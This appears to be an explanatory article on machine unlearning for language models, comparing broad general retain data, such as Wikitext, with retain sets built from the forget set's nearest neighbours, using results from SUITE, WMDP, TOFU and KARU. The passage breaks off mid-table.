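# Choosing and Reweighting Retain Data in Machine Unlearning

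## What unlearning is and how retain data enters it

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, or the influence of chosen training data, while the rest of its behaviour stays the same. Most current work concerns large language models. Their training text comes from huge collections that nobody can fully screen, so the models pick up private details, passages from copyrighted books and information that would help someone build a weapon. A developer could delete the offending text and train again from scratch, but this is usually too expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods instead train the finished model a little further, on a small amount of data, to undo part of what it learned.

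Suppose a developer wants to remove a model's knowledge of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster and keep everything else. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a test called SUITE around this case and three others. They listed 25 facts about the disaster and turned each into several kinds of question. These questions make up the forget set, the examples that represent the knowledge to be removed.

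Deciding what to keep is harder. The forget set has neighbours, which are inputs outside it that resemble it in meaning, wording, sentence form or internal representation (the pattern of numbers that the network computes from the input). The year the shuttle Challenger first flew is a fact about the same spacecraft but unrelated to the disaster, and the loss of the shuttle Columbia is a similar but separate event. The depth of the Challenger Deep, a spot on the ocean floor, shares only a word with the forget set. A question about how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres shares only a sentence form. Questions like the year of Julius Caesar's assassination are much more distant. The cases in SUITE about people follow the same pattern. A model should lose the details of Steve Jobs's illness and still be able to answer other questions about him.

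A developer who wants a model to forget 25 facts can list them, but can't list everything else the model knows. *CURaTE* (Bae, Lee and Yang, 2026) notes that even when the original training data is available, what remains after removing the forget set is too large to train on again. Unlearning methods therefore train on a small subset, called the retain set, to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour. A badly chosen retain set causes collateral damage, which is a loss of ability on inputs that nobody meant the model to forget.

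### The objective and three ways to forget

Most methods minimise a sum of two terms. In the form that Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, describe as common, and with the source of the retain data written in, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[\ell_{\text{retain}}(x;\theta)\big]$$

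Here θ are the model's parameters. The first term falls as the model forgets. The second is the retain loss, which penalizes change on retain data and is averaged over examples x drawn from a distribution q. The number λ sets the weight of preservation relative to forgetting.

Three methods of forgetting recur throughout the literature. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters to increase the model's prediction error on the forget set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Negative Preference Optimization*, also lowers the probability of the forget set's answers, but it scales each update by how probable the answer still is compared with the original model, so the updates shrink as the answer becomes less probable. Representation misdirection (RMU) acts on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers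 at a given layer. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as driving the activations that forget text produces towards a fixed random direction.

The methods differ in how much they need the retain term. Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because prediction error can rise without limit. Zhang and colleagues show that each step can move the outputs by a constant amount even on examples the model has already unlearned, and in their experiments the model soon produced gibberish on everything. They prove that NPO drifts towards this collapse exponentially more slowly. But Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, ran both methods without a retain term on a benchmark of BBC News articles. With either method, the model scored zero on knowledge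 of the articles it should have kept.

### Fitting answers or matching the original model

Two kinds of retain loss are in wide use, and they preserve different things.

One retain loss is the ordinary training loss on correct answers to retain questions. For a question x with correct answer y, it is −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the current model's probability of y given x.

The other matches the original model's outputs. At each position in the text, it compares the updated model's probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the original model's, regardless of whether an answer is correct. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls the KL penalty the standard choice in gradient-based unlearning of language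 models, and uses the version that penalises the updated model most for giving low probability to tokens that the original model gave high probability. RMU applies the same idea to internal activations, penalising the squared distance between the updated and original models' activations on retain text.

A matching loss needs no reference answers, so any text can serve as retain data. It preserves the original model's mistakes along with its knowledge, which is literally required if unlearning is to leave everything else unchanged. The loss is exactly zero at the start of unlearning, when the updated model is still identical to the original. As Peleg and colleagues note, its gradients are therefore small early on, while the forget loss dominates. The matching loss starts to counteract damage only after some has occurred. An answer-fitting loss affects training from the first step, but part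 of its effect is to teach the model things it did not know before.

In the SUITE experiments, Peleg and colleagues had a small Llama model unlearn the Challenger disaster, using a plain retain set of questions on related topics. The original model answered 27.7% of the retain questions correctly. After NPO with an answer-fitting retain loss, it answered 76.5% correctly, but its accuracy on fresh questions about topics at the same distance from the disaster fell from 36.0% to 20.8%. The model had learned the retain set's answers but lost some of the related knowledge the set was meant to protect. JensUn, a method that matches the original model's outputs, left both scores almost unchanged, at 26.9% on the retain questions and 36.0% on the fresh ones.

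That comparison changes the forgetting method along with the retain loss, so the difference may not come from the retain loss alone. Wang and colleagues held the forgetting method fixed, and their results lean towards answer-fitting. With gradient ascent, answer-fitting kept a retained-knowledge score of 34.2 against 23.1 for matching, at a similar level of forgetting. With NPO the scores were 38.6 and 33.3, but answer-fitting also left more of the forget set's knowledge intact. Their score covers the retained news articles and not a graded set of neighbours, and answer-fitting also did well in SUITE as long as the questions came from the retain set. On this thin evidence, matching seems the safer default when the worry is losing knowledge that the retain set leaves out.

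### Damage compared with what?

Measuring damage requires a reference model for comparison. This can be either the original model, before any unlearning, or a model retrained from scratch without the forget set.

The classical standard for unlearning is a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the word "unlearning" should apply only where the aim is to be indistinguishable from that model, either exactly or within a stated tolerance. Retraining for comparison is practical in small settings. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) report in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* on a competition in which nearly 1,200 teams tried to remove the influence of some people's photographs from a network that estimates age from faces. The organisers could retrain that network many times. They multiplied each entry's forgetting quality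 by two accuracy ratios, one for the retained data and one for test data. Each ratio was the entry's accuracy divided by the retrained model's accuracy on the same data.

Language-model work mostly uses the original model as its reference instead of a retrained one, and cost is only part of the reason. Outsiders seldom have the training data. Those who have it may be unable to find every document that taught the model a given fact, and each new request would require retraining again. Often there is no set of documents to delete, because the target is a capability or a topic. Neither WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, nor RWKU, which covers real-world knowledge about well-known people, has a retrained reference. The benchmarks that have one are designed to make retraining easy. TOFU, for instance, fine-tunes a model on biographies of 200 invented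 authors, so retraining means repeating only the fine-tuning with some authors left out.

The two references can give different results, most of all for neighbours. Suppose a model learned the year of Challenger's first flight only from articles about the disaster. A model retrained without those articles would not know the year, so losing it is correct by that standard but collateral damage when measured against the original model. Yoon and colleagues make the same point about a broader ability: if a model's general skill at mathematics comes from unauthorised training data, retraining without that data would remove the skill, so an unlearned model that keeps it has not unlearned. A privacy or copyright claim may well require the retraining standard. For a developer who wants the model to stay the same except for one topic, the original model is the natural reference.

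### Which inputs, and how much each should count

Using the original model as the reference defines what counts as a change, but not on which inputs a change matters. The target distribution, p, is the distribution of inputs on which behaviour should be preserved. The developer rarely has a ready sample from p, and instead takes the retain set from a retain pool of available data, which has its own distribution q. The objective above therefore averages the retain loss over q, but the developer cares about the average over p.

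Weights connect the two. If every input that can occur under p can also occur under q, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\ell(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[w(x)\,\ell(x)], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The factor w(x), called the importance weight, is above one for inputs that are rarer in the pool than in the target and below one for inputs that are more common in the pool. If neighbours make up 2% of the target but only 0.5% of the pool, each neighbour gets a weight of four, and every other input gets a weight slightly below one.

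A developer who draws retain examples from a general corpus and weights them equally implicitly assumes that p equals q, and that the model should be preserved in proportion to what the corpus contains. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to represent the general, non-hazardous knowledge they wanted to protect. The mathematics does not determine p, which could follow the queries that users send, give every school subject the same share, or put most of its mass near the forget set. The developer therefore has to decide which p to protect and how to represent it with data from q.

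This decision is easy to get wrong without noticing, because average accuracy can hide a large loss on a small group of queries. Suppose that 2% of queries are neighbours of the forget set, and that accuracy falls by 40 points on them and stays the same on the other 98%. Average accuracy then falls by only 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 points, which is easy to mistake for noise. Peleg and colleagues, for example, check general ability on 2,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. Their Llama model gets 58% of them right before unlearning, so the standard error of a single score is about 1.1 points. Comparing answers question by question before and after unlearning would be more sensitive, but finding that the whole loss fell on one small group would still require sorting the questions by topic. Li and colleagues saw accuracy on virology and computer security drop sharply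 while overall MMLU accuracy held.

The same arithmetic applies during training because the retain loss is also an average. If neighbours are 2% of the retain data, they contribute about 2% of the penalty for any given amount of change. A parameter update that badly degrades performance on the neighbours but lowers the forget loss can easily reduce the total loss. Raising λ increases the penalty on every change, including those needed for forgetting, but leaves the neighbours' share of the penalty the same.

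Five answers to the question of retain data are on offer:

- Use broad, general text, because no one can foresee every ability that might suffer, and because material close to the forget set may teach the forgotten knowledge back.
- Fill the retain set with the forget set's nearest neighbours, because the damage is likely to be worst there.
- Take p from the model's intended use, and weight the retain data by p(x)/q(x) so that the retain loss reflects that use.
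- Put the most weight on whichever examples unlearning is damaging most, however rare they are in use.
- Change the forgetting step itself, so that there is less damage for retain data to repair.

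## The case for broad, general retain data

A developer who picks retain data by hand can protect only the abilities they think of, and unlearning can damage any of the others. General text avoids this problem because it also exercises abilities the developer didn't think of. A few thousand encyclopaedia passages involve dates, grammar, place names, simple arithmetic and much else that no one would think to list.

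If an ability appears in a fraction f of the retain pool, the chance that n randomly drawn examples all miss it is (1 − f)ⁿ. For an ability that appears in 1% of the pool, a random sample of 1,000 examples has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of missing it. A hand-picked list, however long, will still omit any subject the developer never thought of.

Equal weights also make the most of the data. Unequal weights make an average depend on fewer examples. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise estimate:

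$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With equal weights, the effective sample size is n. Suppose a developer wants neighbours of the forget set to make up 20% of the target distribution, but they make up only 0.5% of the pool. A sample of 1,000 contains about five neighbours, each with a weight of 40, and the effective sample size drops to about 116. Training updates become noisier because five examples carry a fifth of the total weight.

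General text also saves most of the work of collecting retain data, because the same encyclopaedia passages will do for a request about viruses and a request about a novelist. A developer who wants neighbours has to find new ones for each request. Bae and colleagues count the retain examples that existing methods needed on four unlearning benchmarks, and find between 150 and 3,800 per benchmark, 6,594 in all. They argue that collecting enough good data delays the response to each request to forget, and they use this to support a method that needs no retain set. Training on the data is a smaller burden. On RETURN, a benchmark of private details about real people, adding a retain term to gradient ascent raised the time per round of requests from 196 to 230 seconds.

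The last argument is that text close to the forget set may teach the model the forgotten material again. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this as an attack in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*. They made a model unlearn questions on how genes produce traits, then fine-tuned it on questions from other categories, heredity and biological classification. With most unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten questions started below 40%, close to the 35% expected from guessing. It passed 45% after one round of fine-tuning and reached about 50% after five. They did not run a matching test with unrelated text, and during actual unlearning the forget term would counteract this relearning. Even so, the result is a reason to take the risk from nearby retain data seriously.

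### The Wikitext recipe

The same worry shaped the most widely copied choice of retain data. For the WMDP benchmark, Li and colleagues built forget sets from the biology papers behind their test questions and from GitHub passages on offensive computer security. They also built a retain set for each subject. For biology, they sampled papers from across general biology, leaving out those in the forget set and any that matched a list of hazardous keywords. For computing, they searched GitHub for terms such as "data structures", "databases" and "operating systems".

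They used neither and trained on Wikitext instead, because they found in practice that RMU worked better when the retain text clearly differed in content from the forget text, "so as not to relearn the unlearned knowledge".

RMU changes the model's activations on forget text and preserves them on retain text, which may explain why general retain data helped. An ordinary virology abstract shares much of its vocabulary with a paper on making viruses more transmissible, and probably produces similar activations. If the abstract were in the retain set, the retain term would work against the forget term. An article about a medieval battle causes no such conflict, so forgetting is easier. But with only general text in the retain set, the objective doesn't specify where the hazardous topic ends.

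The overall results looked very good. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the hazardous biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Its accuracy on the computer security questions fell from 44.0% to 28.2%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

The scores for single subjects were less reassuring. The figures below are the percentages of MMLU questions that two models answered correctly before and after unlearning. They come from the paper's first release, which used CUT, an earlier version of the method, with the same Wikitext retain set.

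| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| All subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

Both models ended up roughly at chance on virology. The two computing subjects have only 100 questions each, so a change of a few points there means little, but Yi-34B's 38-point drop in computer security is far too large to be noise. Virology supplies only 166 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, so Zephyr's steep drop on it lowers the overall score by about a third of a point.

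Li and colleagues explained that, with Wikitext as the retain set, the method could not precisely separate what to unlearn from what to keep. They released the two unused retain sets, hoping others would get better results with them. The later version of the method, RMU, still removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

They saw the same problem outside hazardous topics. When they used RMU to remove international and professional law, accuracy on jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 37.0%, while overall MMLU accuracy fell from 58.6% to 54.5%. The harm to related subjects evidently depends a good deal on the subject, since removing economics lowered accuracy on econometrics only from 45.6% to 41.2%.

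### Later experience with general text

Wikitext remained the default. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) adopted it because earlier work had used it, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still used it for WMDP. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) used Wikidata, a large database of general facts, also to preserve the model's broad knowledge while it unlearned hazardous topics. Some researchers used the subject-specific sets instead. *CRISP* (2025), for example, used the computing set and 5,000 entries from the general biology set.

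*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that the original recipe of the released corpora and Wikitext was difficult to use on a small Gemma model, especially for biology and for methods other than RMU, because a method could reach a low loss on its own objective and still fail. The researchers therefore had another language model turn the corpora into questions and answers. After trying several combinations, they settled on a retain set that was half Wikitext and half subject-specific questions, which covered material near the forgotten topic. They chose this mix even though they judged retention by overall MMLU accuracy, which hardly changes when a model loses one subject. That is a point in favour of subject-specific data, although the question format may have mattered more than the subject.

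*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), which studies how to remove a model's knowledge of a chosen entity, offers a cleaner comparison. It replaces a retain set of neighbours with general Wiki text and keeps the forgetting method the same. The score on neighbours fell from 0.584 to 0.564 with gradient ascent and an answer-fitting retain loss, and from 0.616 to 0.603 with a matching loss. Forgetting scores changed by less than 0.006 in both cases. The drops on neighbours were only 2 or 3%, far smaller than the collapse in virology. Perhaps removing one entity harms related knowledge less than removing a whole field does.

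A developer can also get breadth by combining several specific tasks. *CLUE* (2025) removed hazardous computer security knowledge using between one and ten specific tasks as the retain set, and compared the results with using MMLU. A single task allowed more thorough forgetting than MMLU did, but the advantage shrank as the number of tasks grew. General ability was lower than with MMLU at first, but caught up at seven tasks and then passed it, even though MMLU was also the test of general ability, which favoured the model trained on it. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) likewise found that a diverse range of neighbours balanced forgetting and retention better than any single kind. Breadth seems useful even to a developer who rejects Wikitext, though *CLUE*'s results suggest that it makes forgetting somewhat harder.

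### Retain data from another subject

The choice of retain data would hardly matter if preserving a model's behaviour on one subject also preserved it on all the others. In a relevant experiment, Wu and colleagues tested what happens when a developer can no longer keep the original retain data and must use similar data instead.

They had Llama 2 unlearn four natural sciences (physics, chemistry, biology and earth science) using ScienceQA, a collection of school questions. In the main experiment the retain set covered language science and social science, and the test of retention covered both. In the substitute experiments they trained on only one of the two and tested on the other. Their score subtracts performance on the forgotten sciences from performance on the retained subjects, with each scaled so that guessing counts as zero and the original model as one. A perfect result is therefore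 about 1. These are the scores when the model unlearned all four sciences at once:

| Method | Retain set covers both subjects | Language science only, tested on social science | Social science only, tested on language science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.675 | 0.415 | 0.452 |
| NPO | 0.943 | 0.834 | 0.789 |
| RMU | 0.767 | 0.818 | 0.920 |
| Wu and colleagues' projection method | 0.988 | 0.857 | 0.851 |

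Three of the four methods did worse with a substitute. RMU did better, but the score combines forgetting with retention, so a model can score higher by forgetting more thoroughly even while it loses some of what it should have kept.

Plain accuracy is easier to interpret. When the model unlearned the four sciences one after another with both subjects in the retain set, most methods kept accuracy on those two subjects within five points of the original model's. In the substitute experiments, most methods lost about 15 points on social science. The projection method, which removes activation directions that the retain text doesn't use, lost less than five.

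So language science was a poor stand-in for social science under most methods, even though neither has much to do with the physics and chemistry that the model was forgetting. This favours broad retain data, since a retain set confined to one subject leaves unrelated subjects unprotected. It is little evidence about subjects close to the forgotten ones, because the experiment included none. The same gap affects another test, in which Wu and colleagues removed WMDP's hazardous knowledge and again used the language and social science questions as retain data. Their method scored 0.90, but the retention test covered only those two subjects, so it would not have detected a collapse in virology.

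### A sample with almost no neighbours

The main objection to general text follows from the same sampling formula that supports it. If neighbours make up one in 10,000 examples in the pool, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. The retain loss then includes no examples of the abilities that unlearning is most likely to damage.

Drawing a larger sample helps little, even though general text is easy to obtain. A sample of 100,000 would contain about ten neighbours, but they would still contribute only about one ten-thousandth of the retain loss.

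General retain data also helps protect related subjects it doesn't specifically cover. A network uses many of the same parameters for different subjects, so keeping its behaviour fixed on general text limits how much it can change on related material. The best example is Zephyr-7B, which lost less than a point on college biology after unlearning hazardous biology, even though no retain set was devoted to biology. The small gap in *From Anchors to Supervision* also fits this explanation.

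But the spread evidently has limits. It didn't reach virology, or jurisprudence when the forgotten topic was law. It can also fail on an easy question when the prompt includes text about the forgotten topic. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge with RMU and still scored 56.4% on MMLU. Its score dropped to 29.4% when a WMDP example was placed before each MMLU question. The model could correctly name the pigment that makes plants green, but it produced gibberish when the same question followed a preface that mentioned biosecurity. Part of the drop may come from the added text being distracting. However, a model unlearned with the paper's own method started at about the same score and got 43.0% on the same prompts, so distraction can explain at most about half of the drop. General text rarely puts a harmless question beside hazardous material,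 so a uniform sample of it would do little for such cases.

Li and colleagues wanted to preserve basic biology and basic computer security, and by that standard the recipe did damage. A defender of general text could also accept this loss. Someone determined to keep a model from helping to engineer a virus might gladly give up introductory virology, particularly if protecting it risked bringing the dangerous knowledge back. That position is coherent, but it changes the target distribution to suit the result. For a developer with the same aims as Li and colleagues, Wikitext is a reasonable way to protect distant subjects, but subjects close to the removed knowledge need some separate protection.

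## The case for retaining the forget set's nearest neighbours

A forget set alone doesn't specify how far the forgetting should extend. Suppose a model has to stop answering 25 questions about the Challenger disaster. It could lose only those 25 facts, but it could also lose everything about the shuttle, produce nonsense whenever the word "Challenger" appears, or stop answering questions that begin "How many seconds after". All of these changes lower the forget loss, and a retain set of articles about medieval battles would penalise none of them. Retain examples close to the forget set would penalise the broader changes. For example, a question about the shuttle's first flight would penalise forgetting everything about the shuttle, and a question about the Challenger Deep would penalise producing nonsense in response to the word "Challenger".

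On this view, the retain set determines the limits of what the model forgets. Peleg and colleagues write that it "defines the effective forget set", and they show what can happen when those limits are unclear. They ran several unlearning methods on data in which the word "Challenger" appeared only in forget questions, then asked ten harmless questions containing the word, such as which American carmaker produces a model called the Challenger. RMU had in effect tied the forgetting to the capitalised word. The model produced gibberish on all ten questions, but when they wrote the word in lower case, it gave plausible, though often wrong, answers.

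### Four kinds of closeness

Neighbours can resemble the forget set in topic, sentence form, wording or internal representation, and a retain set that covers one kind of neighbour may miss the others. Researchers judge how close topics are by profession, by links between Wikipedia pages, or by having a language model rank subjects. They can compare sentence form and wording from the text of the questions alone. Comparing internal representations requires running the model, and two questions that look unrelated to a reader may have similar representations.

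### Questions of the same form

Earlier work on making models forget people mostly looked for neighbours by topic. *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* (Chang and Lee, 2025) tested whether sentence form matters more than topic.

In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had to forget ten prominent people, represented by 150 questions. In the other, a Llama 2 model trained on TOFU's invented authors had to forget two of them, or 1%, represented by 40 questions.

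To compare sentence forms, they first had GPT-4o replace names, dates, organisations and titles with a placeholder. "What year did Michael Crichton graduate from Harvard Medical School?" became "What year did {X} graduate from {X}?" They then scored each pair of masked questions, s₁ and s₂, by

$$\text{sim}(s_1,s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

Here d is the Levenshtein distance (the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other), and |s| is the length of string s. A score of at least 0.75 counted as the same form, and a score of 0.4 or less counted as a different form.

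When three or more forget questions shared a sentence form, Chang and Lee put other names into that form and kept the questions that the original model answered correctly. This gave 212 sentence-form neighbours for the real people. They also wrote 150 questions about others in the same professions and 182 about associates, defined as people whose Wikipedia pages link to the target's page and are linked from it. Both sets had to differ in form from the forget questions, so the comparison separates form from topic.

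They ran gradient ascent, NPO and two methods that train the model to respond with "I don't know". One of these fine-tunes directly on such refusals, and the other, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model to favour a refusal over the original answer. They tuned all four methods to reach a forgetting score between 0.65 and 0.75, so that none would appear to preserve more ability merely because it had forgotten less. They measured retained ability by averaging four scores: word overlap with the correct answer, similarity in meaning to the original model's output, the probability of the correct answer, and whether the output follows logically from the correct answer.

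Without any retain data, the sentence-form neighbours of the real people lost the largest share of their score under every method. With gradient ascent they lost 51%, compared with 42% for associates and 43% for people in the same profession. With DPO the losses were 82%, 76% and 70% respectively. Questions that matched the forget set in both form and topic did even worse.

The TOFU results are less clear, because Chang and Lee describe the same pattern there but the scores in their appendix mostly show the opposite. Gradient ascent lowered scores by 42% on questions about other authors and by 35% on sentence-form neighbours. The two refusal methods also lowered scores more on other authors, and NPO lowered both by 61%. Each group had only 34 questions. The evidence for sentence form therefore comes mainly from the results for the ten real people.

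Questions that share a sentence form usually also ask for the same kind of fact. Every question of the form "When was X born?" asks for a date of birth. When Chang and Lee paraphrased the questions, sentence-form neighbours still lost more than the others under gradient ascent (56% versus 49%). So the wording can't be the whole cause, and the model may partly be losing its ability to supply a certain kind of fact. This makes little difference to the choice of retain data, since the same questions would protect against both causes.

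### Which neighbours protect which

Chang and Lee then put each group of neighbours in the retain set in turn and tested all three groups. The table, calculated from the paper's scores, shows the average percentage of the original score lost for the real people across the four forgetting methods.

| Retain set used in training | Retain loss | Loss on associates | Loss on same profession | Loss on sentence-form neighbours |
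|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 58.3 | 57.4 | 65.8 |
| Associates | Answer-fitting | 50.2 | 50.1 | 61.0 |
| Same profession | Answer-fitting | 57.3 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| Sentence-form neighbours | Answer-fitting | 53.7 | 50.2 | 46.8 |
| Associates | Matching | 59.6 | 62.0 | 67.4 |
| Same profession | Matching | 59.4 | 62.1 | 63.9 |
| Sentence-form neighbours | Matching | 53.8 | 53.7 | 58.3 |

Training on sentence-form neighbours protected those neighbours better than training on either of the other two sets, by 14.7 points with an answer-fitting loss and 7.35 points with a matching loss. Although it left out the other groups, it was the best choice for all three with the matching loss, and it practically tied for the best on people in the same profession with the answer-fitting loss.

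The retain sets chosen by topic helped surprisingly little. With a matching loss, every group did slightly worse with a retain set of associates than with none. This may be because Chang and Lee held forgetting at the same level throughout, so a run with a retain term may have needed stronger forgetting updates to reach it.

Contrary to the averages, with NPO and answer-fitting, retaining the same-profession set protected sentence-form neighbours better than retaining those neighbours themselves, leaving a score of 0.409 against 0.374. The paper describes no separate test questions within each group, so some of the 14.7 points may come from testing the model on questions it had trained on, though that can't explain the gains on the other groups. Even the best result in the table is a loss of nearly 47%, so on this evidence well-chosen neighbours reduce the damage but don't come close to preventing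 it.

### The same entity, and 16 degrees of distance

Chang and Lee's models had to forget everything about a person, so no question about that person could serve as retain data. SUITE's topics are narrower. A model that forgets the Challenger disaster should still know about the shuttle, so questions about the shuttle can serve as retain data. They are closer in topic to the forget set than questions about a forgotten person's associates.

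Peleg and colleagues sorted the retain questions into 16 tiers, from 0 (closest) to 15 (most distant). For the Challenger disaster, tier 0 covers other facts about the shuttle, tier 1 the Columbia disaster, tier 2 the Apollo 1 fire and tier 10 the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. Tiers 0 to 10 each have 25 questions for training and 25 different ones for testing. Tiers 11 to 15, which include the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Apollo 11 mission, appear only in the test. Separate sets of sentence-form, shared-word and general-knowledge questions supply both training and test data.

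SUITE compares its training data with a coarser version modelled on an earlier dataset. The coarser version's retain questions came only from tiers 1 to 5, and its forget questions all asked directly for a fact about the disaster. SUITE also trains on reverse questions, which give the fact and ask for the event. Models trained on each version took the same SUITE test, which counts a fact as remembered if the model gives it in response to any phrasing of the question.

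The table shows results for the small Llama model as percentages. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with a retain loss that fits answers, and PDU treats forgetting as a constrained optimisation problem.

| Method | Tier 0 accuracy, coarse data | Facts remembered, coarse data | Facts remembered, SUITE data | Retain accuracy, coarse data | Retain accuracy, SUITE data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
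| Original model | 44 | 100 | 100 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 16 | 4 | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 16 | 96 | 12 | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 12 | 92 | 36 | 39.5 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 0 | 100 | 100 | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| JensUn | 0 | 12 | 0 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 4 | 0 | 47.1 | 50.5 |

With the coarse data, four of the six methods reduced accuracy on tier 0 to zero. JensUn was one of them, although it had kept its accuracy on fresh questions from tiers 1 to 5. Preserving the model's answers about Columbia and Apollo 1 evidently did not preserve its answers about the shuttle Challenger itself. Accuracy on sentence-form questions also fell, from 36% to 6% with gradient difference and to between 20% and 26% with NPO, PDU and JensUn.

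Switching to SUITE's data raised overall retain accuracy for every method except NPO, which lost only a point. NPO's result is better than that loss suggests, because the share of facts the model remembered fell from 96% to 12%.

The large gain for gradient difference calls for more caution. SUITE changes the forget questions along with the retain questions, and Peleg and colleagues retuned each method for the new data. For gradient difference, retuning lowered the learning rate tenfold and doubled the relative weight on the retain loss. Both changes would reduce damage whatever the retain data contained.

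In an appendix experiment that changes only the retain data, Peleg and colleagues trained JensUn++ on SUITE with one group of retain questions missing at a time. Overall retain accuracy fell from 50.5% to 48.5% without sentence-form questions, to 49.5% without shared-word questions, and to 50.0% without general knowledge. The test has about 650 questions, so the largest drop is about 13 answers. The model recalled none of the forgotten facts in any run. Accuracy on shared-word questions rose from 62% to 68% when the training data left them out, perhaps because the tier 0 questions already contained the word "Challenger".

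This is weak support for any one of these groups, and it comes from the method that already did the least damage. The experiment also did not remove tier 0, whose effect looks much larger. JensUn++ scored 0% on tier 0 after training on the coarse data and 36% after training on SUITE. Tier 0 has only 25 test questions, but a rise from zero correct answers to nine is more than noise. The retain questions about the shuttle are the likely cause, because extra forget questions about the disaster would hardly help a model remember the shuttle's first flight.

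The benefit also extended to topics outside the training data. When Peleg and colleagues unlearned all four SUITE topics from the Llama model at once, accuracy on tiers 11 to 15 stayed within four points of the original 57.2% for every method they tested except gradient difference, which lowered it to 50.4%. Accuracy on tier 0 was harder to preserve. In a Ministral model unlearned the same way, it fell from 38.7% to between 10.7% and 26.7%, depending on the method, even though the retain set included tier 0 questions. These losses would be serious for a developer who needs the model to keep answering questions about the shuttle.

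### How JensUn++ uses its retain data

JensUn++ is the method that Peleg and colleagues built alongside SUITE. On forget questions it trains the model to give a fixed refusal, sometimes starting partway through the original answer so that the model learns to break off. On retain questions it penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original model's outputs, a bounded and symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ. Its combined loss is

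$$L = \lambda_f\,\alpha\,L_f + \lambda_r L_r, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert g_r\rVert}{\lVert g_f\rVert + \varepsilon}$$

where L_f and L_r are the forget and retain losses, g_f and g_r are their gradients with respect to the model's output scores, and ε is a tiny constant. The factor α applies once both losses exceed a small threshold.

The rescaling addresses a weakness of matching losses, which have little effect until the model has already changed. While the retain gradient is small, α is also small, which limits the forgetting updates. As the model drifts from its original behaviour on the neighbours, both terms grow together. After the four topics were unlearned in sequence, 3% of the targeted facts remained in the Llama model, and its retain accuracy fell from 53.2% to 51.6%. PDU kept retain accuracy slightly higher, at 51.8%, but 33% of the facts remained in its model.

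### Choosing neighbours by internal distance

Writing tiers by hand takes work for each new request, and a person can only include neighbours they recognise. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, use the model's activations to pick the neighbours instead. Their method, KARU, uses reinforcement learning that rewards the model for refusing questions about a forgotten person and for answering other questions as before.

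Before training, KARU runs every retain example through the model once and measures its Mahalanobis distance from the forget set:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(h_x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h_x-\mu)}$$

Here h_x is the model's internal representation of example x, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the forget examples' representations. A difference counts for less in directions where the forget examples themselves vary widely. KARU then ranks the n retain examples from closest to furthest and draws each with probability proportional to

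$$w(x) = 1 + \beta\,\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\text{rank}(x)}{\lceil \alpha n\rceil}\right)$$

In this formula, α is the fraction of examples that get extra weight, and β sets how much they get. In one of Xu and colleagues' settings, α is 10% and β is 3. The closest example then has a weight of almost 4, an example in the middle of the closest tenth has a weight of 2.5, and every example outside that tenth has a weight of 1. The closest tenth supplies about 22% of the retain examples drawn during training, compared with 10% under uniform sampling.

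Xu and colleagues tested KARU on RWKU with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They started from an existing reinforcement-learning method and added KARU's three parts one at a time, under two training algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The scores measure overlap with the correct answers, so lower is better for forgotten people and higher for neighbours.

| Version | Forgotten people, PPO | Neighbours, PPO | Forgotten people, GRPO | Neighbours, GRPO |
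|---|---|---|---|---|
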